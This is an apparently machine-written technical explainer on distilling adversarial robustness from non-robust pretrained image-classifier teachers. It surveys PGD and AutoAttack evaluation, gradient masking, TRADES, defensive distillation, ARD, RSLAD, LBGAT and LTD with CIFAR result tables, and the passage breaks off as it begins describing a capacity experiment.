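# Training adversarially robust students with large pretrained teachers that are not robust themselves

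## What a teacher that is easily attacked can and cannot supply

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal features of another, the teacher. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep classifying an input correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause a mistake. Engineers who want a robust student usually distil from a teacher that is already robust. Making such a teacher means training it on attacked inputs, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes as typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Faster variants exist, but the extra training time still matters for a large pretrained model.

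Most large pretrained models are trained without attacked inputs. They are accurate on ordinary images but easy to attack. A non-robust teacher is such a model whose outputs or features are used as training targets for another model, the student. Whether the student can become more robust than its teacher depends on which of the teacher's outputs it copies, and on which images.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

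An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies within a small fixed distance of an input the classifier gets right. For images, researchers usually measure this distance as the largest change to any pixel value, and they call the maximum allowed change the perturbation budget, ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to about 3 percent of that range.

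Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified images. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a specified attack and budget. The choice of attack matters because an attack is a search that can miss adversarial examples. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

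$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here L is the classifier's loss, θ its weights and y the true class. Each step computes how the loss changes with every pixel and moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls the image back inside the budget. PGD-20 is the same attack run for 20 steps.

PGD depends entirely on the gradient, so if the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, the attack fails even when adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a simple way it can happen. A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every decision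 the same but pushes the probability of the top class to almost exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes so small that it is rounded to zero. Croce and Hein found that almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero on one defended model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third attack looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. Across 49 deterministic defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy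 than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases. The robust accuracy of a network from Zhang and colleagues fell from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%. Another defence kept 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% under the version with the ratio loss.

Gradient masking was common before tests of this kind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that masking may be present when an attack without access to the gradients succeeds where an attack with full access fails, since more information should never make an attacker weaker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list of five warning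 signs misses some cases, so their absence proves little. A student's robustness therefore deserves some suspicion if it was measured only with PGD, particularly if training involved unusual scaling of the logits, as distillation often does.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

The defence that has held up best is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem:

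$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current weights, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is an ordinary weight update on the attacked images. Because each update changes the weights, training has to run a new attack for every batch, which is where the extra compute goes.

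Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean images. The other, which they call the boundary error, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each. Later papers mostly write it in this form:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

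CE is cross-entropy with the true label, f(x) is the model's probability distribution over the classes, and x' ranges over the images within the budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. (Zhang and colleagues themselves write the second term with a general loss and call its weight 1/λ.)

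Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 with a small ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

The KL term compares the model's output on an attacked image with its own output on the clean one. It uses no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The clean output can also come from another model.

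### Soft labels and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced distillation in its modern form as a way to compress large models. The student trains on the teacher's whole probability distribution, the soft label, where ordinary training uses a single correct class (the hard label). The probabilities of the wrong classes carry information about which classes resemble each other. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, though, and this information then has almost no weight in the loss. So Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

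$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose a teacher's logits for a photograph are 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.437 | 0.324 | 0.240 |

Cat ranks first and dog second at every temperature. At T = 3, the resemblance between cat and dog is large enough to affect training, and at T = 10 the three classes are hard to tell apart. The student uses the teacher's temperature during training and returns to T = 1 afterwards. Softening also scales the gradients by roughly 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label loss by T² when they mix it with a hard-label loss.

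Soft labels can carry a surprising amount of information. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels, but 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, having learned about them only from the small probabilities of 3 that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. These results are for clean images, and a non-robust teacher can supply this kind of information.

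Temperature has also made students look more robust than they are. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed *defensive distillation*, which trains a student at high temperature on an undefended teacher's soft labels, without any attacked images. When the student goes back to T = 1, the logits entering its softmax are larger than those in the training loss by a factor of the training temperature. Croce and Hein explain vanishing gradients by the same rescaling. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues attribute the defence's gains to gradient masking and note that later attacks broke it.

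### Five ways to use a non-robust teacher

The teacher's output on an image x is q(x), the student's is p(x), and x' is a version of x altered to attack the student. Researchers have used the teacher in at least five ways.

- Its output on the clean image is the target for the student's output on the same clean image, with loss KL(q(x) ‖ p(x)). This is ordinary distillation, and it is the form in which Goldblum and colleagues found that non-robust teachers fail. It can also replace only the label term of TRADES, which leaves the student's own consistency term to deal with attacks.
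- Its output on the clean image is the target for the student's output on the attacked image, with loss KL(q(x) ‖ p(x')). Goldblum and colleagues built this loss for robust teachers. Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, use it with a teacher that is not robust.
- Its output on the attacked image is the target, with loss KL(q(x') ‖ p(x')). Now the teacher has to process x' as well.
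- Its features, meaning the activations of some inner layer, are the target. A typical loss is the squared distance between the student's features on x' and the teacher's on x.
- Its top class becomes a hard label for images nobody has labelled, and ordinary adversarial training follows. A close relative in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a standard model's outputs as TRADES targets for the extra images, clean and attacked alike.

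Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared three distillation losses on CIFAR-10 with everything else held equal. Their teacher was adversarially trained, so the results are not evidence about non-robust teachers, but they show how much depends on the images the student trains on. At a budget of 8/255, the teacher scored 42.48% under AutoAttack. A student of the same architecture scored 0.52% when it matched the teacher on clean images only. It scored 41.64% when its outputs on attacked images were matched to the teacher's outputs on the clean versions, and 37.49% with a loss that combined feature matching and hard labels. At 2/255, the last two methods scored nearly the same, at 73.62% and 73.55%, while clean-only matching reached 30.72%. Since clean-only matching transferred almost no robustness from a robust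 teacher at 8/255, it is unlikely to work better with a non-robust one.

Melis and colleagues also prove that matching a fixed clean output on a given attacked image is equivalent to adversarial training with a soft label, up to a constant that does not depend on the student. The gradient for the student's logit of class i is $p_i(x') - q_i(x)$, which does not depend on the teacher's output on x'. Unlike a hard label, for which the loss keeps falling as the student pushes the correct logit further above the rest, a soft label has a finite optimum. In the example above (at T = 1), that optimum is a cat logit exactly 3 above the dog logit.

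### Why the teacher's own fragility need not matter

The following argument is an explanation put together from two standard inequalities and does not come from the distillation papers. (A published risk bound for CLIP, a family of pretrained models that classify an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of class descriptions, is a separate result.)

Take one image with true class y. Let q be the teacher's output on the clean image and p the student's output on an attacked version. The total variation distance between q and p is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of classes. The class y by itself is one such set, so

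$$q(y) - p(y) \le \mathrm{TV}(q, p).$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the KL divergence, with natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,p) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)/2}.$$

Putting the two together gives

$$1 - p(y) \;\le\; \big(1 - q(y)\big) + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)/2}.$$

The left side is the probability that the student, under attack, assigns to the wrong classes. The term 1 − q(y) is the teacher's error on the clean image, which includes low confidence in the right class as well as outright mistakes. The KL divergence is the matching gap between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output on a version of that image attacked to fool the student. The teacher's output under attack does not appear in the inequality, because the teacher is given only clean images in this arrangement. The inequality would therefore be the same even if an attacker could drive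 the teacher's robust accuracy to zero.

Suppose the teacher assigns the right class probability q(y) = 0.95. If the matching gap is 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so the student assigns that class at least 0.85 and its decision is correct. If the gap is 0.5, the square root is also 0.5, and the inequality guarantees only 0.45, so another class could have probability 0.55. The student can in fact be wrong at this gap. With two classes, the KL divergence between a teacher output of (0.95, 0.05) and a student output of (0.497, 0.503) is about 0.5, and the student chooses the wrong class.

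For a whole dataset, one can average both sides. If the mean teacher error is 0.05 and the mean gap is 0.02, the student's mean missing probability under attack is at most 0.15. The student can misclassify an image only when at least half of the probability is missing, so it errs on at most 30 percent of images under attack. This guarantee is loose, but it holds even if the teacher has no robustness at all.

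The inequality covers every image within the perturbation budget only if the gap is small at the worst of them, and training can only search for that image with PGD. If the student's gradients are masked, PGD will underestimate the gap, and the guarantee can fail without the training loss showing it. The gap can also be larger on new images than on the training set. Reducing the gap takes the most computation, and the student has to do it through its own adversarial training. A non-robust teacher can save only the computation needed to make the teacher robust.

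The same reasoning applies to the other uses of a teacher. Matching the teacher only on clean images makes p(x) close to q(x) but does not constrain p(x'). Adding the TRADES consistency term fixes this by keeping p(x') close to p(x) and therefore, by the triangle inequality for total variation, close to q(x). When the teacher labels the attacked images, its error on x' matters instead of its clean error, so its vulnerability matters to the extent that attacks on the student transfer to it. They transfer perfectly at first if the student starts as a copy of the teacher. Features are not class predictions, so a small feature distance protects the decision only to the extent that the final layer does not amplify it. Using the teacher to assign hard labels to extra images introduces only its clean errors, as label noise.

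### Why a better teacher may not help

A more accurate teacher lowers the clean-error term but may also raise the matching gap. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example of this, though they built it for a different purpose. Points lie along a line, and the true class flips every ε. The best possible classifier on clean points makes no errors, but an attacker can change its prediction at any point by moving that point at most ε. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error on this problem.

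A student can copy the constant teacher with a matching gap of zero. No student can copy the perfect teacher under attack, because some points lie within ε of two clean points of opposite class. At such a point, the student would have to match two contradictory targets, both given with certainty. Whatever it outputs, its total variation distance from at least one target is a half or more, so by Pinsker's inequality the gap for that target is at least 0.5. Reducing the teacher's clean error from one half to zero therefore gives the student no guarantee.

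Real images of different classes, such as cats and trucks, are presumably not interleaved this finely, so the obstacle is more likely to be the student's capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A small student may therefore be unable to reproduce a large teacher's sharp outputs and keep them stable across the whole perturbation budget, even where a larger network could.

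Raising the temperature makes the teacher's targets easier to match but leaves less room for error. The student's decision is safe as long as the total variation distance stays below half the difference between the teacher's top two probabilities. For the cat photograph, this limit is about 0.41 at T = 1 but only about 0.09 at T = 3. Only experiments can show whether raising the temperature reduces the distance faster than it reduces the limit.

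## Two early experiments in which non-robust teachers failed

Most of the early evidence against non-robust teachers comes from two papers, published in 2019 and 2021. In the 2019 paper, students that learned from a standard teacher on clean images had no robustness. This confirmed the earlier failure of defensive distillation. In the 2021 paper, students that trained on attacked images were much less robust when they learned from a standard teacher's soft labels than from a robust teacher's.

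### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* uses the same architecture for the teacher and the student because the aim is to resist attacks, not to compress a model. Both networks train at the same high temperature. The test attack changes a few pixels so that the network assigns an image to a chosen wrong class. Its reported success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

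The paper's argument for the defence starts from the derivative of the student's output with respect to a pixel. Let $p_i$ be the probability of class i, and let $g_i$ be the derivative of that class's logit with respect to the pixel $x_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l \neq i} p_i\,p_l\,(g_i - g_l).$$

Raising T would make this derivative smaller if the logits stayed fixed, and a small change to the image should then have less effect on the output, but the student learns larger logits that offset the higher temperature. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the average total size of a network's logits as 5.8 without distillation and 482 after distillation at T = 100. At test time T returns to 1 and the logits stay large, so every product $p_i\,p_l$ in the sum is close to zero, and so is the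 gradient. This is the masking described in the previous section.

Carlini and Wagner modified the original attack to divide the logits by T and then take gradients through the softmax. On MNIST, the modified attack made distilled networks predict the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images, changing 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

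The defence held up better against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step where PGD takes many small ones. In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped this attack. Dividing the logits by T did not make the attack work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Defensive distillation gave little protection against stronger attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three such attacks, one for each of three ways of measuring the change to an image. All three succeeded on every test image from MNIST and CIFAR-10 against students distilled at T = 100. Distillation did increase the change needed. On CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen target class, the largest change to any pixel rose on average from 0.013 to 0.023,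 still below the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) in later work. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant.

The original paper's analysis also gives a simpler reason to expect failure. The distillation loss is lowest when the student's output equals the teacher's, so ideal training would produce a copy of the undefended teacher that is just as easy to attack.

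### The 2019 experiment on clean images

Goldblum and colleagues wanted to know whether a small network could learn robustness from its teacher without adversarial training of its own. This would save time, since distillation on clean images took about 5 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 41 for adversarial training. Their standard teacher was a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. One student had the same architecture, and the other was a MobileNetV2, a mobile-device network with about 2.3 million parameters.

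The students trained on CIFAR-10 at temperature 30 with the loss KL(q(x) ‖ p(x)) and no hard-label term. Goldblum and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 (teacher) | 94.75% | 0.0% |
| Its ResNet-18 student | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| Its MobileNetV2 student | 93.53% | 0.0% |
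| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 (teacher) | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| Its ResNet-18 student | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| Its MobileNetV2 student | 76.86% | 38.21% |

The zeros are conclusive for these students, since gradient masking can only inflate robust accuracy.

The 40.13% calls for more caution, because it was measured only with PGD and because Melis and colleagues later got only 0.52% under AutoAttack from a robust teacher and clean images. Goldblum and colleagues' other tests also show that the transfer is fragile. A WideResNet-34-10, a larger network with about 46 million parameters, scored 45.75% after adversarial training, but its MobileNetV2 student scored 5.46%. With the ResNet-18 teacher, the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 9.65% when a hard-label term was given just 5% of the weight.

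Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack. They matched the logits directly, with no softmax or temperature. Their robust ResNet-18 teacher scored 41.5% and its student 30.4%, so some of the student's robustness is real. Teachers that had trained for much longer were still robust but could not pass their robustness on to a student. Seguin and colleagues suspect that such teachers overfit the training images, which are the only images the student sees.

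They also edited the robust teacher's logits to find out which part of them made the student robust. In one version, they kept the robust teacher's logit values for each image but assigned them to classes according to a standard teacher's ranking. The resulting labels were as soft as the robust teacher's. The student's clean accuracy rose to 87.86% and its robust accuracy fell to 0.00%.

This makes it unlikely that temperature caused the zeros in 2019. Changing the temperature alters the values in a soft label but not the order of the classes, and in this experiment even a robust teacher's values did not help when the classes were in a standard teacher's order.

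Seguin and colleagues also kept only the robust teacher's top class in its place and shuffled the rest, which left the student with 13.3% robust accuracy. They then corrected the teacher's logits for the roughly one in five training images it had misclassified, by swapping the values for the predicted and true classes, and robust accuracy dropped to 0.1%. The little robustness that survived the shuffling had come from the robust teacher's mistakes, and a standard network makes far fewer mistakes on its training images.

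### Standard teachers with attacked images

The students in the table above never saw an attacked image, so their failure has no bearing on whether a standard teacher can supply targets for adversarial training. An appendix to the same paper tests this. It uses the method that Goldblum and colleagues had designed for robust teachers, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD):

$$\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_T(x)\,\|\,p_T(x')\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big).$$

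The subscript marks outputs at temperature T. PGD finds x' by maximising the student's cross-entropy with the true label, and the teacher receives only x. The defaults for CIFAR-10 are T = 30 and α = 1, and setting α to 1 removes the second term. All the students below are MobileNetV2s.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, hard labels | 80.50% | 46.90% |
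| TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD, standard ResNet-18 teacher | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD, standard WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 84.43% | 42.51% |
| ARD, adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD, TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |

With a standard ResNet-18 as teacher, training the student on attacked images raised its robust accuracy from zero to 44.61%, as expected from the inequality in the previous section. It is less clear whether the teacher contributed anything. Compared with training on hard labels, using the teacher raised clean accuracy by 3.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points, and TRADES reached almost the same balance without a teacher.

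Both robust teachers did better by more than five points of robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues had suspected that a standard teacher would estimate class probabilities badly on attacked images. That cannot be the direct cause here, because ARD uses the teacher's outputs only on clean images, so the difference must come from the soft labels for those images.

PGD-20 is also the only attack reported for the students of standard teachers. Goldblum and colleagues ran longer attacks and attacks with many restarts on the student of the TRADES-trained teacher, and the student's accuracy barely changed.

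### The 2021 comparison of soft labels

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, ran a more direct comparison of soft labels and used AutoAttack. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), removes hard labels altogether. In the notation used so far, with the student's output first as they write it, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'),q(x)\big).$$

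The attacked image x' maximises KL(p(x'), q(x)) within the budget, so the attack also uses the soft label. Training ran for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The temperature was 1 throughout.

The student was a ResNet-18 and the dataset CIFAR-10. Zi and colleagues trained it on three kinds of label:

- *Robust soft labels* are the outputs of a WideResNet-34-10 that had trained with TRADES.
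- *Natural soft labels* are the outputs of a WideResNet-34-10 that had trained normally, so this is the non-robust teacher.
- *Smooth soft labels* come from label smoothing, which needs no teacher. It moves a fixed amount of probability from the true class to the others, and does so identically for every image.

The first three rows below show the comparison from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*. The last row shows ordinary adversarial training from the same paper, also run for 300 epochs. PGD uses 20 steps, AA is AutoAttack, and the best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD accuracy.

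| Labels | Clean, best | PGD, best | AA, best | Clean, last | PGD, last | AA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust soft labels | 83.38% | 55.94% | 51.49% | 83.33% | 55.61% | 51.32% |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 53.12% | 47.88% | 85.26% | 49.70% | 43.92% |
| Natural soft labels | 85.02% | 47.12% | 42.87% | 84.99% | 46.69% | 42.08% |
| Hard labels | 83.96% | 49.21% | 44.73% | 84.29% | 44.69% | 40.99% |

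Under AutoAttack, students trained on natural soft labels scored 8.6 points lower than those trained on robust soft labels at the best checkpoint and 9.2 points lower at the last. Zi and colleagues conclude that labels from non-robust models can significantly harm robustness distillation, and the comparison with robust labels clearly supports this. The comparison with label smoothing is arguably more damaging to the case for non-robust teachers, because labels from a trained teacher with 46 million parameters did worse than labels from a fixed formula, by 5.0 points at the best checkpoint and 1.8 at the last.

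The comparison with hard labels is less clear. Natural soft labels gave 1.9 points less robust accuracy than hard labels at the best checkpoint but 1.1 points more at the last, because the network trained on hard labels lost 3.7 points late in training and the one trained on natural soft labels lost only 0.8. Ordinary adversarial training for its usual 100 epochs beat natural soft labels at both checkpoints, with 45.83% and 43.64%, but its loss also differs in having no term for clean images. These results don't suggest that a standard teacher's labels are better than no teacher, but they don't establish that they are worse.

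One likely reason for the poor result is that the natural labels were hardly soft. Zi and colleagues observe that natural labels concentrate more on the true class than the other two kinds of label do. If a label gives the true class 0.999 and divides the rest equally among the nine other classes, the student can match it only by keeping the correct logit about 9.1 above the others across the whole perturbation budget. With 0.9 on the true class, the required gap is only about 4.4. A higher temperature would have closed some of this difference, but Zi and colleagues fixed it at 1 because they found a higher one unnecessary with robust labels, a finding that may not hold for a standard teacher.

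Goldblum and colleagues' standard teachers had the opposite problem, if anything. For the cat photograph in the previous section, the student's margin for error in total variation falls from about 0.41 at T = 1 to about 0.02 at T = 30. When they varied the temperature for ARD from 1 to 50, they used a robust teacher, and the student's robust accuracy stayed between 48.77% and 50.42%. The two papers therefore tried standard teachers in adversarial training only at temperatures 1 and 30, with different students and losses.

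Neither paper combined a standard teacher's soft labels with hard labels on the attacked images or with the consistency term from TRADES. Later experiments in which standard teachers did improve robustness made similar changes. The tables also don't show the spread over repeated runs, which matters for gaps of one or two points.

The standard teachers were also very different from large pretrained models. The largest was a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the student's own training set, so it could offer the student little knowledge from outside that set. A larger teacher would not necessarily have done better, since Zi and colleagues found that even robust teachers stop helping a ResNet-18 beyond a certain size. But a model such as CLIP differs in its training data as well as its size, and neither experiment varied the data.

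## Soft labels from a standard classifier during adversarial training

Three other methods got better results from standard teachers by changing how the student uses the teachers' soft labels. Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) trains the teacher and the student together. Low Temperature Distillation (LTD) softens the teacher's labels and applies them only to clean images. Contrastive Knowledge Transfer based Adversarial Training (CKTAT) also softens the labels but applies them to attacked images, and it starts the student as a copy of the teacher.

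In all three methods, the student trains on attacked images and the teacher receives only clean ones, so the inequality from the first section applies. They differ mainly in how they keep the student's outputs under attack close to the teacher's clean ones.

### Training the teacher alongside the student

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) begins with a fixed teacher. Let t(x) be the teacher's logits on the clean image x and s(x') the student's logits on the attacked image x'. The student's loss is the mean squared difference between t(x) and s(x'), with no hard-label term, although PGD still uses the true label to find x'. The student classifies x' as the teacher classifies x if each student logit differs from the teacher's by less than half the gap between the teacher's two highest logits.

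A fixed teacher may have logits that the student cannot reproduce under attack. LBGAT therefore trains both networks from random weights at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta_s,\,\theta_t}\; \mathrm{MSE}\big(s(x'),\,t(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(t(x)),\,y\big).$$

The squared error updates both networks, pulling their logits towards each other, while the cross-entropy term keeps the teacher accurate. The teacher should end up with logits that the student can maintain under attack.

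This also makes it less certain that the teacher stays non-robust. The teacher never processes an attacked image, but it learns partly from the outputs of a robust network, and Seguin and colleagues found that a network can gain some robustness that way.

LBGAT uses a ResNet-18 teacher and a WideResNet-34-10 student, which is about four times as large. Cui and colleagues tested the student with AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. The last row is for training with the consistency term from TRADES added, with weight β = 6.

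| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT with consistency term, β = 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

On CIFAR-10, LBGAT is barely more robust than TRADES at β = 6, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher. Lowering β to 1 gives TRADES the same clean accuracy as LBGAT but reduces its robust accuracy by more than four points. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT's clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher than that of TRADES at the same robustness.

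A fixed teacher also helped, though the only evidence comes from PGD-20. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 52.87% with ordinary adversarial training, 55.40% with a fixed teacher and 56.60% with LBGAT. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 27.46%, 30.20% and 34.30%. Joint training scored higher than the fixed teacher, but the difference can't be attributed to joint training alone, because the fixed teacher was an ensemble of two large networks and the joint one was a ResNet-18.

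A version of LBGAT built on TRADES, which presumably generates its training attacks differently, scored 57.55% under PGD-20. Adding a hard-label term for the student lowered this to 55.50%, and replacing the squared error with a KL divergence lowered it to 56.10%. The hard-label result supports the idea that the student should learn from the teacher alone. In another test, the teacher and student shared their convolution weights, and only their normalisation layers were separate. This lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 27.05% to 24.02%, so the teacher seems to need its own weights.

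### What "low temperature" means in LTD

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, argue that hard labels are simply wrong for many images. ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses", and many of its pictures show several objects. A standard network's soft label can express this kind of ambiguity. The LTD loss is TRADES with the teacher's label in place of the hard one:

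$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),\,q_\tau(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Here $q_\tau(x)$ is the teacher's output at temperature τ, and λ is about 6. The teacher and student have the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 the teacher is a normally trained WideResNet-34-10 with a clean accuracy of at least 94.5%.

The best temperature in LTD was 5, which makes the labels softer than the teacher's ordinary output. This is low only compared with defensive distillation, which trained students at temperatures as high as 100.

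In LTD, τ divides only the teacher's logits, which matters more than the value of τ. In Hinton and colleagues' version of distillation, and in ARD, the temperature divides both networks' logits, so the outputs match only when the student's logits have the same gaps as the teacher's, however high the temperature. In LTD, the outputs match when the student's gaps are one fifth as large. If the teacher's logit for the correct class is 10 above the next highest, the student's needs to be only 2 above, which should be much easier to maintain under attack. The student also trains and runs at the same temperature, so its logits don't suddenly grow after training the way they did in defensive distillation.

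Chen and Lee varied τ on CIFAR-10:

| Labels | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Teacher, τ = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| Teacher, τ = 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| Teacher, τ = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| Teacher, τ = 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| Teacher, τ = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| Teacher, τ = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| Teacher, τ = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

Robust accuracy hardly changes between τ = 3 and τ = 8 and then collapses. At τ = 15, the student resisted nearly every attack during training, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Chen and Lee attribute this to gradient masking. Masking can therefore still occur with a fixed student temperature if the labels are soft enough. The student's clean accuracy of 94.72%, about as high as the teacher's, is also a warning sign.

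At τ = 5, LTD gains two points of robust accuracy over TRADES. Some of this may come from other training settings, since Chen and Lee also list a network of the same size from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), which used a similar loss with hard labels and scored 53.94%. The gain is 0.7 points when both methods use adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison gives gains of 2.3 points in robust accuracy and 3.9 in clean accuracy. The largest reported gain is on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, from 38.14% to 42.08%, but the comparison network there came from another project with its own training recipe.

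Chen and Lee support their choice of temperature with a small calculation for two classes. Suppose softening changes a label from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.99, 0.01). The new label is closer to the truth, measured by cross-entropy, if the second class's true probability is above 0.4%. Softening further, from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.75, 0.25), improves the label only if that probability is above about 22%. A little softening therefore improves the labels of images that are even slightly ambiguous, while strong softening improves very few. This argument concerns the accuracy of labels on clean images and does not by itself explain an increase in robustness.

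They also tried an adversarially trained teacher but rejected it because the student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 82%.

### The capacity experiment

Standard teachers helped the mostly large students trained by Cui et al. and by Chen and Lee, but not the small students trained by Goldblum et al. and by Zi et al. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) suspected that student size explains the disagreement, and that a standard network's predictions are too difficult for a small adversarially trained student to learn.

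They tested this by using standard teachers in five methods, once with WideResNet-34-10 and once with ResNet-18. Three of the methods, ARD, RSLAD and IAD, normally use robust teachers. ARD and RSLAD are described in the previous section, and IAD is similar to ARD but also uses the student's own output on clean inputs as a target. The baseline is ordinary adversarial training on hard labels, and PGD is the only attack.

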